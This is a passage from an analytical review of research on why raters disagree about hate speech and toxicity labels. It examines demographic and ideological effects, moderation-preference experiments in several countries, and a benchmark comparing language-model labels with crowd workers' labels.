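| Measuring Hate Speech | Hate speech in social media comments | 1,385 | 4.0 | None |
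| D3CODE | Toxicity of online comments | 4,309 | 31.7 | Concern for care |
| CTDP | Toxicity of comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan | 10,958 | 4.7 | Being fine with seeing the comment; wanting it removed |

In Measuring Hate Speech, neither age nor political ideology had an effect that held up alone, but their combination did. Among conservatives, older raters tended to give lower hate speech ratings than younger ones, while among liberals they tended to give higher ones. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite tendencies and find little. Van Dijk's point that people belong to several groups at once is compatible with this result, but CDA did not predict this combination. The effect also does not depend on the text, so it is a difference in how strict raters are.

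In POPQUORN, older and younger raters differed modestly in how they read comments. The more hateful words a comment contained, the more offensive older raters found it, while younger raters' scores depended less on such words. The age gap therefore varied with explicit wording, whereas CDA leads us to expect the widest gaps for implicit discrimination.

The result from D3CODE fits the theory better. Its raters had answered a questionnaire about moral values, including "care", the importance they attach to protecting vulnerable people from harm. Maurer and colleagues split the raters at random into two halves and fitted a separate model to each. Care was the only rater characteristic retained on its own in both models. Age, gender and country were not, as we would expect if beliefs matter more than demographic categories. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 study by Davani, who also led the work on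 D3CODE, in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. However, if valuing care raises or lowers a rater's scores for every text, that is only a difference in threshold.

About 40% of the surviving effects in D3CODE were interactions between a rater characteristic and particular kinds of words. For instance, women and men reacted differently to words related to prostitution. Maurer and colleagues suggest that women may rate comments with these words as more toxic because the slurs target women, which would support the prediction that gaps depend on whom a text attacks. But only about half of all the surviving effects appeared in both halves of the raters, even though the two halves had similar backgrounds and the same instructions.

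Some of the surviving effects arose by chance from which raters received which comments. In Measuring Hate Speech, Hindu raters seemed to respond differently to slang and misspellings. When the researchers inspected the data, they found that comments full of non-standard words had happened to go to more Hindu raters, who mostly judged them not hateful.

### A predictor that nearly restates the label

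CTDP was too large for the software, so Maurer and colleagues fitted models to three random subsets, together about 16% of the data. In all three, people who were fine with seeing a comment rated it less toxic, and people who wanted it removed rated it more toxic.

These answers are attitudes to the same comment being rated. Someone who has just called a comment toxic will usually also want it removed, so the predictor nearly duplicates the label. A measure of belief should be independent of the labels, so this one adds almost nothing to the evidence for CDA.

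Including the wish for removal may also have hidden the effects of more general beliefs. Suppose that religious raters find comments about sex more harmful, so they rate them as more toxic and want them removed. Among people who equally want a comment removed, religion may then make little difference to the toxicity rating. A regression that holds the wish for removal constant would show no effect of religion, even though religion had caused the higher ratings. Politics, religion and gender may therefore be relevant even though they did not remain as predictors on their own in CTDP. The importance of religion to a rater did remain a predictor in at least two of the subsets, but only in combination with wanting the comment removed.

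### What strict shrinkage can hide

A model with hundreds of possible effects needs some protection against chance findings. The POPQUORN model had 455, and an ordinary test at the 5% level would flag about 23 of them even if none were real. Maurer and colleagues used a "horseshoe" prior, which starts from the assumption that most effects are close to zero. For each effect bⱼ, it assumes

bⱼ ~ Normal(0, (τλⱼ)²)

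where τ is shared by all the effects and λⱼ belongs to one of them. If most effects are negligible, τ becomes small and pulls everything towards zero, but an effect with strong evidence behind it can escape through a large λⱼ.

A prior of width w shrinks an estimate with standard error s to w² / (w² + s²) of its original size. In an invented example, an estimate of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.05, which makes it just significant in an ordinary test. If w is 0.02, only 14% of the estimate remains, or 0.014. An estimate of 0.50 with the same standard error might lead to a prior width of 0.5, which would leave 99% of it.

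This procedure is better suited to finding a few strong effects than the many small ones CDA may imply, with ideology mattering slightly more for one group of words and slightly less for another. It can also miss a real influence that several related questions share, because each question may look dispensable on its own. Maurer and colleagues call their method "quite a conservative approach" and warn that dividing CTDP into subsets may have reduced the number of effects they found there.

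Another limit is that the text features count words, and none directly records whom a comment attacks or whether its hostility is implicit. The invented housing comment contains no slur and names no group, so it would score much like a harmless complaint about a late bus on most of these features.

Some effects disappeared even without shrinkage. Pei and Jurgens had earlier found that age, race and education affected offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN. Maurer and colleagues repeated their analysis using ordinary regressions without a horseshoe prior. They first allowed only for differences between texts. When they also allowed for each rater's general strictness, every demographic effect that had been significant stopped being significant.

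The effects themselves barely changed. The estimate for Black raters was 0.18 points in the first regression and 0.19 in the second, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160, and its p-value from 0.00004 to 0.24. The first regression treated the 13,036 ratings as if each came from a different person, when in fact 262 people had given about 50 each. If ratings by the same person correlate at ρ and each person gives m ratings, ignoring this makes the squared standard error of a group difference too small by a factor of about

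1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here the squared standard error grew about 12.8-fold, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.24. So about a quarter of the variation that the texts did not explain seems to come from raters' lasting habits. The groups are too small to show whether the differences between them are real or come from a few strict individuals, so a non-significant result is not evidence that the groups agree.

### Two peaks in the ratings of one text

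In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Dimitris Tsirmpas and John Pavlopoulos of the Athens University of Economics and Business measured polarisation, where the ratings of a single text form two separate peaks. Unlike an agreement coefficient, a polarisation index is designed to detect opposing groups of raters.

Suppose ten raters score a comment on a five-point scale. Four choose 1, one each chooses 2, 3 and 4, and three choose 5. The main peak is at 1, with four raters. Moving away from it, the count falls from four to one, stays there, and then rises by two at the end of the scale. The index divides the largest such rise by the height of the main peak:

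(3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5

The index would be 0 if the counts only decreased with distance from the peak, as in 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and 1 if five raters chose each end of the scale.

With few raters, a single rating can easily distort the index. If five people's ratings are spread across the scale in counts of 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the index is also 0.5, but only one person's rating produces the second peak.

To link polarisation to groups, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos first calculate the average index within a group, for example among the women who rated each comment. They then form random groups of the same size from the same comment's raters and calculate the average index again. With W for the first average and R for the second, the group's score is

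(W − R) / (1 − R)

If women agree with one another but not with men, each gender separately will have one peak while a random mixture will have two.

The researchers applied this method to CTDP, to the ratings collected by Sap and colleagues, and to DICES, two datasets about the safety of chatbot conversations. Their latest results are more mixed than their conclusion that gender and race consistently explain polarisation. At least one ethnic group had a statistically significant score in every dataset except Sap's. Gender was significant only in Sap's and the larger DICES dataset. In CTDP, the significant scores included those for Black, bisexual and transgender raters (the last based on 31 ratings), but not those for liberals or conservatives.

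Some of these results changed between versions of the paper. In Sap's data, white raters' score was 0.14 and significant in an earlier version, but is 0.0004 in the latest. In CTDP, gender is no longer significant, and the latest analysis also uses far fewer ratings (1,253 by white raters, down from 45,306).

The direction of the scores is a more basic problem. According to apunim's *Module Documentation*, which accompanies the researchers' software, a positive score means that group differences increase polarisation. But the formula gives a negative score when groups agree internally and oppose each other, because W is then smaller than R. A worked example in apunim's *Usage Examples* confirms this. Group A rates two comments low and group B rates them high, with little disagreement inside either group. The scores are −1.35 for A and −1.78 for B. For group A, W is 0, so the printed score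 implies that R is about 0.575:

(0 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) ≈ −1.35

In the latest version of the paper, the formula still conflicts with the stated meaning of its sign. Until the researchers resolve this, the scores show only that a group's polarisation differs from that of a random mixture. Black raters in CTDP might share a reading that sets them apart from others, as CDA would predict, or they might be unusually divided among themselves. The results are not yet evidence for either possibility.

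### Disagreement that no grouping explains

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also asked whether any grouping of raters, known or unknown, could explain all of a comment's polarisation. For comments with few raters, they tried every possible group of at least three people to find the one with the lowest index. If even that group was polarised, they counted the remaining polarisation as disagreement that no grouping could explain.

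They found such comments in CTDP and in Sap's data, where five or six people typically rated each text, but none in the chatbot datasets, where dozens did. They suspect the small panels lacked members of some unrecorded group whose views would have explained the ratings.

A simpler explanation is that the finding may have more to do with the size of the panels than with any limit on what positions or beliefs can explain. If five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, splitting them into two pairs and the person who gave a 3 would explain all of their disagreement. But a group must have at least three members, and every group that large has an index of at least 0.5, so by this definition no grouping explains the disagreement.

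The researchers also repeatedly drew raters at random to find out when their estimates stabilised. Beyond about 20 raters per text, adding more made little difference. Of the four datasets that Maurer and colleagues used, only D3CODE averages more than that. The figure of 20 depends mostly on the chatbot datasets, since the others have too few raters per text to test larger panels. Raters disagreed less sharply about the chatbot texts, so more contentious material might need larger panels.

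### Why the two analyses differ

CTDP is the only dataset that both teams analysed, so some of the differences between their findings could come from the data. The teams also asked different questions. Maurer and colleagues looked for characteristics that raise or lower a person's ratings, while Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos looked for groups whose members disagree with each other more, or less, than a random mixture of raters does.

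If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic to the same degree, gender has no effect on the average rating, so the regression would not retain it as a predictor on its own. The regression could still detect the pattern through an interaction between gender and a text feature, but only if that feature distinguished the two comments. The polarisation method compares the groups comment by comment, so it would detect the disagreement without any information about the wording. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos warn against pooling ratings from different comments because opposite disagreements cancel out.

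Their method is weaker at separating group effects from individual ones. It shuffles the raters of each comment independently, ignoring that the same person may have rated dozens of others. In Sap's second study, each person rated about 18 posts on average, so a few people with unusual habits could make a group look distinctive on many comments at once. The same mistake made POPQUORN's demographic effects seem secure. The polarisation results also can't distinguish differences in strictness from differences in interpretation, since a strict group and a lenient one will produce two peaks in the ratings even if they interpret every comment alike.

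The regression is somewhat better evidence for CDA because it accounts for how strict each annotator is, and because a belief, concern for care, predicted labels where demographic categories alone did not. But neither team tested the theory's most distinctive claim, that the gap reverses when the target changes.

### Guessing one person's label

A more practical question for dataset builders is whether information about a rater helps predict that person's next label. A difference between group averages doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose 75% of liberals and 65% of conservatives would call a comment toxic. The best guess for anyone in either group is "toxic", so knowing a rater's politics wouldn't change the guess. Concluding from the group average that a particular liberal must find the comment toxic is an example of the ecological fallacy, and would be wrong a quarter of the time.

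Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested the value of demographic information on a sample of CTDP with 5,002 raters and 111,780 ratings. They trained a language model with a separate output layer for each rater, which learned from the roughly 22 comments that person had labelled. A second version added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group, such as all women or all people aged 25 to 34. For a third version with the same structure, they shuffled the raters between groups at random to remove the real demographic information.

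| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

The figures are F1 scores out of 100. For both "toxic" and "not toxic", the score combines the share of the model's guesses that were right with the share of the actual labels it found. Real groups did no better than shuffled ones. Results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar, with no statistically significant differences.

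However, every version was trained on the person's own ratings, so the experiment shows only that demographics added nothing beyond those ratings. Demographics might still help with a rater who has not labelled anything yet. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested one characteristic at a time and did not include politics or any measure of belief.

The team returned to the question with larger language models in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). Training on raters' gender, age, race and education again brought no significant improvement, but training on each rater's own past ratings brought a relatively large one. This is compatible with Van Dijk's account, because past ratings may reveal a person's beliefs better than age or gender does. But past ratings also reflect temperament, strictness and habits of using the scale, so using them to predict a rater's next rating does not necessarily reveal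 the rater's ideology.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) dispute the earlier negative result in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They argue that giving each rater a separate output layer fails when most people have labelled only about 20 texts, and that single characteristics are too crude. Xu and Jurgens also consider sparse labels an important weakness of such designs. Zhang and Çöltekin instead combined characteristics such as education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality into one profile for each rater. During training, their model moved two raters' profiles closer when the raters gave a text the same label and further apart when they disagreed.

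Their main results seem to show a large gain from profiles. On Measuring Hate Speech, F1 rose from 0.415 for a model that used only the text to 0.725 for one that also used profiles. On CTDP, it rose from 0.486 to 0.645. But the gain depended heavily on the software that converted the texts into numbers:

| Text encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with profiles | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with profiles |
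|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

With BERT or RoBERTa, the improvement for hate speech nearly disappears and is smaller than the typical variation between training runs. The improvement for toxicity is still about three or four points.

The comparison also favours profiles because of the training labels. Zhang and Çöltekin trained the models with profiles on individual labels and the text-only model on majority labels, then tested both on individual labels. Part of the gain could come from the better training labels. A text-only model trained on individual labels would have shown whether it did, but the only one in the comparison had the separate output layers they criticise.

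Even a real gain would not show that groups share a way of reading. The researchers kept training and test texts separate, but nearly all the test raters for hate speech, and about two thirds of those for toxicity, had also rated training texts. A combination of education, age, politics, race and several other details may fit only one or two of the roughly 2,300 hate speech raters, so the model could use it to identify a rater and learn how that person tends to label. Testing the model on raters who were not in the training data would show whether it had learned about groups.

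Zhang and Çöltekin also ranked the characteristics by how often raters with similar learned profiles shared them, relative to random pairs of raters. For hate speech, the ratios were 2.59 for education, 2.57 for political ideology, 1.65 for gender and 1.21 for race. But a characteristic with few categories can't reach a high ratio. Two random raters had the same gender about half the time, so gender's ratio could not have exceeded about 2 even if every similar pair had the same gender. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that education or ideology influences labels more than gender or race does.

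### Rater race and the wording of comments

Even if a profile barely improves predictions, some kinds of wording may still matter more to one group than to another. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, looked for such differences in 44,813 records from Measuring Hate Speech, all for comments about people of colour. They reduced the meaning of each comment to 62 numbers, based on which words tend to occur in similar contexts, and fitted the regression

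score = a + β·x + γm + δ·(xm)

where x stands for the 62 numbers and m for whether the rater is white or a person of colour. The coefficients in β describe which kinds of wording go with high hate speech scores in general. Those in δ describe how that relationship differs between the two groups, so they play the same role as the interaction between group and topic in a mixed-effects model.

The interaction was statistically significant but small, explaining 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the shared pattern and the rater's race. The whole model explained about 66% of the variation in scores, so the interaction explained about 0.65% of the total. Both groups tended to give high scores to text containing slurs, calls for killing or comparisons with vermin.

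The kinds of wording associated with the small differences between white raters and raters of colour depended on the word representations used. In Ostrowicki and Plisiecki's first analysis, white raters' scores were more closely tied to openly violent language and disease metaphors, and those of raters of colour to material that depends more on context, such as emotional remarks about race and quarrels in Spanish within a community. This pattern seems to fit CDA. When they repeated the analysis with another set of word representations, the interaction remained significant but the associated wording changed considerably. They recommend treating these themes as ideas for further studies. Their regression also does not account for the same people and comments recurring in the data, so its p-values are probably too small.

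The score may be a more serious problem. Measuring Hate Speech uses a statistical model to estimate each comment's severity from raters' answers to ten questions, correcting for lenient and strict raters. The correction removes much of any difference in raters' thresholds, which ought to make a difference in how they read the comments easier to isolate. But if each comment has a single score, everyone who rated it is assigned that score, whatever they answered. The interaction would then reflect which comments white raters and raters of colour happened to receive, much like the accidental link between Hindu raters and slang. Repeating the regression on each person's own answers would avoid the problem.

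## One hateful post shown to people in ten countries

Researchers who reanalyse existing datasets are limited to the comments people happened to post, and their word counts seldom show whom a comment attacks. In an experiment, researchers can change the target of a post and keep the rest of its wording constant. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, did this with 13,475 people in Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, Greece, Slovakia, South Africa, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey ran in October and November 2024, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025), where Theocharis works.

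Participants first placed themselves on a political scale and said how they weighed free speech against protection from harm. Later they read a post demanding that "they" be punished and calling them "filthy animals". The researchers had adapted the post from an example that X, formerly Twitter, gave of a violation of its rules. Each participant learned that the person under attack differed from the attacker in one randomly chosen way: skin colour or ethnic group, gender, or sexual orientation.

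Participants then chose what platforms such as Facebook or X should do. They could leave the post alone, add a warning label, reduce its reach, remove it permanently or suspend the account. Theocharis and colleagues grouped the last two options as "hard moderation".

### Three targets and ten countries

Support for removal or suspension was 69.2% when the target was gender, 71.9% for sexual orientation and 74.2% for ethnicity. Only the difference between gender and ethnicity was statistically significant. Countries differed much more, from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France. In log-odds, the largest differences are

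ethnicity − gender: log(0.742 / 0.258) − log(0.692 / 0.308) ≈ 0.25

France − United States: log(0.821 / 0.179) − log(0.561 / 0.439) ≈ 1.28

The gap between countries is about five times as large as the gap between targets. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the extremes of ten countries tend to lie further apart than the extremes of three targets. Still, American support for removal or suspension was low for every target, as we would expect from a threshold difference. Americans' answers also varied more by target than those in most other countries. About 48% supported removal or suspension when the target was gender, compared with about 60% for each of the other two targets.

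These averages do not directly test CDA's prediction about targets, since opposite tendencies on the left and the right could cancel out. The better test is whether the gap between left and right changes with the target.

### The left-right gap and the French exception

In eight of the ten countries, people on the right were less likely than people on the left to want the post removed or the account suspended. Theocharis and colleagues compared someone near the left end of each country's population (the 10th percentile of the political scale) with someone near the right end (the 90th). The gap in these eight countries ranged from 14 percentage points in France to 24 in the United Kingdom. They detected no gap in South Africa or Slovakia.

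The researchers highlight two countries where the gap between left and right depended on the target. In France, the right wanted less moderation than the left when the post targeted ethnicity, but politics made little difference when it targeted gender or sexual orientation. In Sweden, left and right differed over gender and ethnicity but not over sexual orientation, where support for hard moderation was high across the political spectrum.

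The French result is what CDA would predict if people on the French right were less inclined to side with ethnic minorities. But Theocharis and colleagues noticed it while looking at three targets in each of ten countries, and only about 460 French participants saw each version. A pattern like this could easily turn up somewhere by chance. The right did not become stricter than the left in either country.

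Overall, the experiment counts against the prediction about targets, but it was a weak test because the post did not name any group. CDA's prediction depends on readers knowing whether the target is one of "us" or one of "them". A participant who read that the victim had a different skin colour from the attacker could picture a Black victim and a white attacker or the opposite, and a victim of "a different gender" could be a woman or a man.

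The post was also extremely explicit. Theocharis and colleagues chose it because they reasoned that any differences found even in such a clear case would probably be robust. That makes it a good choice for studying differences in strictness but a poor one for studying differences in reading, because CDA predicts that people's readings differ least when the language is explicit.

### Free speech as a rival explanation

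Participants' views on free speech predicted their answers more consistently than their politics did. They rated the importance of free speech relative to the harm it might cause, from 0 (free speech comes first) to 100 (protection from harm comes first). The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was significant in every country, ranging from 11 points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States. In most countries, support for hard moderation levelled off above the midpoint of the scale.

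This suggests an explanation that does not require people to read the post differently. Suppose that person j wants post i removed when

hᵢⱼ > tⱼ

where hᵢⱼ is how harmful the post seems to that person and tⱼ is how much harm they think a platform should tolerate. A committed supporter of free speech has a high t. They may find the post as vile as everyone else does and still want it left up. Differences in t are threshold differences, whereas a reading difference changes h. The ten-country results mostly fit differences in t.

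The free-speech question is fairly similar to the question whose answer it predicts, since people who put protection from harm first have already accepted the main reason for removing a hateful post. But it is about speech in general, and the researchers asked it before showing anyone the post, with other questions in between. This makes it a more independent measure than wanting a comment removed, which nearly duplicated the toxicity labels in CTDP.

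The result would not show that beliefs change what readers find in a text, even if valuing free speech is part of an ideology, as a defender of CDA could argue.

### What American partisans would remove

For *Illusory interparty disagreement* (2024), Solomon, Hall and colleagues asked 3,357 Americans to judge four profiles each in December 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas. Each profile described a series of posts and named their target as Black people, Jews, Palestinians or white people. The sender's party and position (private citizen, elected official or professor) also varied at random, as did the content of the posts, which ranged from criticism through incivility and dehumanising language to incitement. Participants decided whether they would remove the posts and deactivate the account if they ran the platform.

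Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted, much as CDA would, that Democrats would prioritize censoring posts against minorities and Republicans would prioritize censoring posts against white people. The prediction was wrong about Republicans. Like Democrats, they were more likely to censor posts against Black people and Jews than posts against white people. Across all participants, the removal rates were 60.4% for posts against Black people, 58.6% for posts against Jews, 54.8% for posts against Palestinians and 54.6% for posts against white people.

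The parties disagreed mainly about how much to censor. On most comparisons, Democrats were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to remove posts or deactivate accounts, and they were stricter even about posts against white people. This is close to a pure threshold difference. The clearest exception was that Democrats were more likely to censor posts against Palestinians than posts against white people, while Republicans treated the two alike.

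The gap also varied with the content, from 4.1 points for deactivating accounts that had only posted criticism to 24.9 points for removing dehumanising posts. This appears to contradict CDA, which predicts wider gaps for less explicit hostility, although criticism of a group is not necessarily implicit discrimination. The gap for criticism may also be small because few people in either party would deactivate an account over it.

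Republicans' reluctance to censor might conceal prejudice. Solomon and colleagues cite earlier research in which more prejudiced people were more likely to endorse free speech when race was involved, but not otherwise. But in their own experiment, Republicans were also more lenient than Democrats about posts against white people, which suggests a fairly general principle. Sap and colleagues found a less uniform pattern, since supporters of free speech were lenient about anti-Black posts but harsher about dialect posts.

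Participants also predicted what a typical Democrat and a typical Republican would do. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would censor posts against white people and underestimated how often they would censor posts against Black people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would censor posts against white people and Jews. So each party expected the other to favor its own side more than it did. A dataset builder who uses raters' politics to guess how they will label posts could make the same mistake.

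An important limit of the experiment as a test of CDA is that the profiles stated whom the posts attacked and what kind of content they contained, which CDA predicts readers will disagree about. Two people may agree that dehumanising posts about Black people should be removed, but disagree about whether a particular joke dehumanises anyone. Comparing the parties also can't reveal an assumption that both share. Solomon and colleagues suggest that prejudice against Palestinians may help explain why both parties prioritised protecting Black people and Jews.

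### Targets that divide the parties

Three researchers from the ten-country study had earlier found much larger effects in the United States, where the posts targeted more politically divisive groups. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments from 2022 with 5,130 participants in total. The targets were LGBTQ people, billionaires, and drivers of pickup trucks with Christian bumper stickers. Some posts only expressed opposition to the group, while others were uncivil, intolerant or threatening.

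About 58% of participants wanted the platform to do something about attacks on LGBTQ people, even if only to add a warning label. The figure was 36% for the Christian drivers and 21% for billionaires. The gap between the parties also depended on the target:

| Type of post | Democrats' lead when the target is LGBTQ people | Democrats' lead when the target is Christian drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to the group but not toxic | 21 points | About 0 |
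| Uncivil | 25 points | 21 points |
| Intolerant | 45 points | No clear difference |
| Threatening | 36 points | 15 points (borderline) |

The figures show how much more likely Democrats were than Republicans to want some action. A constant difference in strictness can't easily explain the row for intolerant posts. A gap of 45 points requires a difference of at least 1.9 in log-odds. If Democrats were stricter by that much about the Christian drivers, and 36% of participants overall wanted action, the gap there should have been roughly 40 points (assuming equal numbers from each party), but the researchers found no clear gap.

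The posts without toxic language are the most similar to the housing comment. One complained that Hollywood keeps "pushing stories about gay couples", and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want something done about it. Across the three targets, 45% of participants who saw a post of this kind said "intolerant" best described its language, and 39% said "civil". People evidently disagreed about how to describe such posts as well as what to do about them. But the partisan gap was larger for the openly intolerant posts about LGBTQ people, so these results do not support the prediction that implicit language produces the widest gaps.

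Where the parties differed over the Christian drivers, Democrats were again stricter, although Republicans are more likely to identify with that group. In a second study, 3,734 people saw posts attacking either a Democrat or a Republican. Democrats were about 6 points more likely than Republicans to want action even when the victim was a Republican.

Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, found clearer signs that people favour their own side. In 2019, they showed 2,622 people in Germany and the United States eight mock social media posts each. The posts ranged from calls to ban Muslims from entering the country to death threats. Participants rated how hateful each post was, and this rating is much closer to a harm label than a decision about removal is.

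On a scale from 0 to 100, people on the left rated the posts about 6 points more hateful on average than people on the right did. The left gave higher ratings to posts against women, Muslim immigrants and the political left, but not to posts against the political right. This supports the prediction that the gap depends on the target, although Munzert and colleagues do not report that the right gave higher ratings to posts against the political right. The overall gap remained when the researchers looked only at insults and violent statements, so disagreement about policies such as immigration doesn't fully explain it.

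They also tested whether people reacted more strongly when they shared the victim's politics but not the attacker's. The estimated difference in perceived hatefulness was 10 points across both countries combined, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 16. The effect was stronger in the American sample and not statistically significant in the German one. They found no comparable bias by gender. Women rated posts as more hateful than men did, and not only when the posts attacked women.

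The evidence therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose their targets. Politics and targets interacted most clearly when the targets were groups that divide left and right, such as LGBTQ people, Muslim immigrants and political opponents. Participants in the ten-country experiment had less reason to take sides because the victims were unnamed. But Solomon and colleagues also named their targets and found mostly a threshold difference, so naming the group is not enough to produce a reading difference.

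### Judging a post and wanting it removed

Most of these experiments asked what a platform should do. A person can find a post hateful and still want it left up, because they distrust platforms, value free speech or would rather deal with it themselves. Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, surveyed 984 American adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. Those who supported free speech more strongly were more likely to prefer tools for filtering their own feeds over platform-wide rules.

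Munzert and colleagues asked participants how hateful each post was and what sanctions it deserved. People wanted heavier sanctions for posts they found more hateful, but the two judgments were far from identical. About 60% of participants called the statement that women should be punched in the face "very" or "extremely" hateful, while no more than 52% wanted it deleted.

Americans and Germans gave broadly similar hatefulness ratings, and in both countries participants found more than 60% of the posts at least somewhat hateful. But Americans wanted the platform to take no action on 47% of the posts, compared with 37% among Germans. The low American figure in the ten-country experiment may therefore reflect what Americans think platforms should do more than how they read the post.

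Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) separated the two judgements more directly in a study of misinformation, *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. They showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans false headlines and told them fact-checkers had established that the headlines were false. Democrats wanted to remove 69% of them and Republicans 34%. Some participants believed the headlines anyway, but the gap was much the same among those who rated them inaccurate. Democrats were also less willing to remove headlines that favoured their own party (64% against 75%), while Republicans showed no such difference. False headlines are not hate speech, but the result shows that people can judge a text the same way and still disagree about removing it.

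Judgements about hatefulness and removal can even move in opposite directions. Munzert and colleagues found that participants rated the second to eighth posts they saw as less hateful than the first, yet were more inclined to delete them. If a dataset builder had asked only one of these questions, raters would have seemed to grow either more lenient or stricter during the session, depending on the question.

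## Posts about a United States election labelled by people and by language models

The moderation experiments used a small number of posts that researchers had written or selected. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had both people and language models label ordinary posts. Their benchmark contains 97,696 posts that appeared on X between October 2024 and July 2025 and included both "election" and "2024". A post could receive any or none of five labels: conspiracy, sensationalism, speculation, hate speech and satire.

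Six language models labelled the whole collection. Thirty-four Mechanical Turk workers used the same definitions to label a random sample of 1,000 posts, with three workers per post. Sixteen workers were liberal or very liberal, 11 were centrists, six were conservative or very conservative, and one did not say. Fourteen were Democrats, 16 were independents and three were Republicans. Any finding about right-leaning workers therefore rests on about six people.

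### Ideology and the five labels

Wang and colleagues measured the link between ideology and each label with Cramér's V, which is 0 if every group applies a label equally often and 1 if a rater's group fully determines the answer. For a yes-or-no label,

V = √(χ² / N)

where χ² measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if ideology made no difference, and N is the number of judgements. "Speculation" had the strongest link, with V = √(222.49 / 3,000) ≈ 0.27. The square of V is about 0.07, so ideology accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in this label.

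Centrists used "speculation" most, and its correlation with how far right a rater stood was only about −0.07, so the difference was mostly not between left and right. The definition described unverified claims circulated for political advantage. Centrists may be readier to see partisan motives on both sides, but a few centrists who used the label very often could also have produced the result.

Raters further to the political right applied the "hate speech" label more often, though the correlation was weak (about 0.14). They applied "speculation" slightly less often, so they were not simply using every label more.

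However, the statistical tests treated some 3,000 judgements by 34 people as independent. Each person judged about 88 posts. If judgements by the same person were correlated at 0.24, as estimated for POPQUORN, the full set would provide only about as much information about group differences as 137 independent judgements. The link between ideology and "speculation" would then only just remain statistically significant, and the correlation for "hate speech" would not.

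### Whom the posts attacked

If the "hate speech" result is real, it conflicts with the results for anti-Black posts, which conservatives rated as less racist than liberals did. It also differs from most of the moderation experiments, in which the right was more lenient.

The targets of the posts might explain the contrast. If the ideological square applies to readers as well as writers, conservatives should notice hostility more readily when a post attacks Republicans. But Wang and colleagues do not break down their results by target, so the paper does not show whether conservatives flagged more attacks on their own side in particular or more posts regardless of target.

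Another dataset from the same election gives no reason to assume that the posts mainly attacked the right. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, scored the toxicity of 261,501 original posts on X with Perspective API. Republican-leaning posts were only negligibly more toxic than Democratic-leaning ones. In random pairs with one post from each side, the Republican-leaning post scored higher only 1.4 percentage points more often than the Democratic-leaning one. These scores don't identify targets either, but if hostile posts mostly attack the other party, they suggest that the two parties were attacked to a similar degree.

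The definition of hate speech covered both identity-based hostility and false statements that damage a person's reputation. A Trump supporter could apply the label to an accusation against Trump because they believed it was false. That is a different judgement from whether a post is racist, which may also be part of why the two studies reached opposite results.

### How a label can divide groups and still produce agreement

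Wang and colleagues describe agreement on "speculation" as relatively high, even though ideology influenced that label most. Both could be true. Suppose two equally large groups with different ideologies label 100 posts. Everyone agrees on 73 of them, applying "speculation" to 35 and not to the other 38. On the remaining 27, everyone in one group applies it and nobody in the other does.

Cramér's V is then 0.27, as in the benchmark. Two raters from the same group always agree, and two from different groups agree on 73 posts, so a random pair agrees about 86% of the time. Kappa is about 0.73, which is high. Ideology explains all of the small amount of disagreement in this example.

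The benchmark's human raters behaved differently. Pairs of them agreed on "speculation" only 67.9% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the five labels, with a kappa of 0.21 and an alpha of 0.15. Ideology explained little of their disagreement.

### Six models and the people they matched

The language models were two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all older than the leading models of 2026. They agreed with one another much more than the people did. The table gives average kappas and omits sensationalism because the paper's figures for it are inconsistent.

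| Label | Between two people | Between two models | Between the majority of three models and the majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

High agreement between models is weak evidence that their labels are right, because models from different companies learn from overlapping text. Similarly, six tenants from the same waiting list would probably agree about the housing comment because they share the same circumstances.

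Wang and colleagues also emphasise that groups of three models caught about 85% of the posts that most human raters had labelled "speculation". But individual models applied this label to between 33% and 59% of all posts. A model that applied it to a random 59% of posts would still catch about 59% of those that most raters had labelled "speculation".

The researchers compared the models only with the human majority, so they did not test whether the models agreed more with one political group. If the workers were assigned to posts at random and did equal amounts of work, conservatives made up at least two of the three raters on only about 7% of posts. Agreement with the human majority in this benchmark therefore largely means agreement with liberals and centrists.

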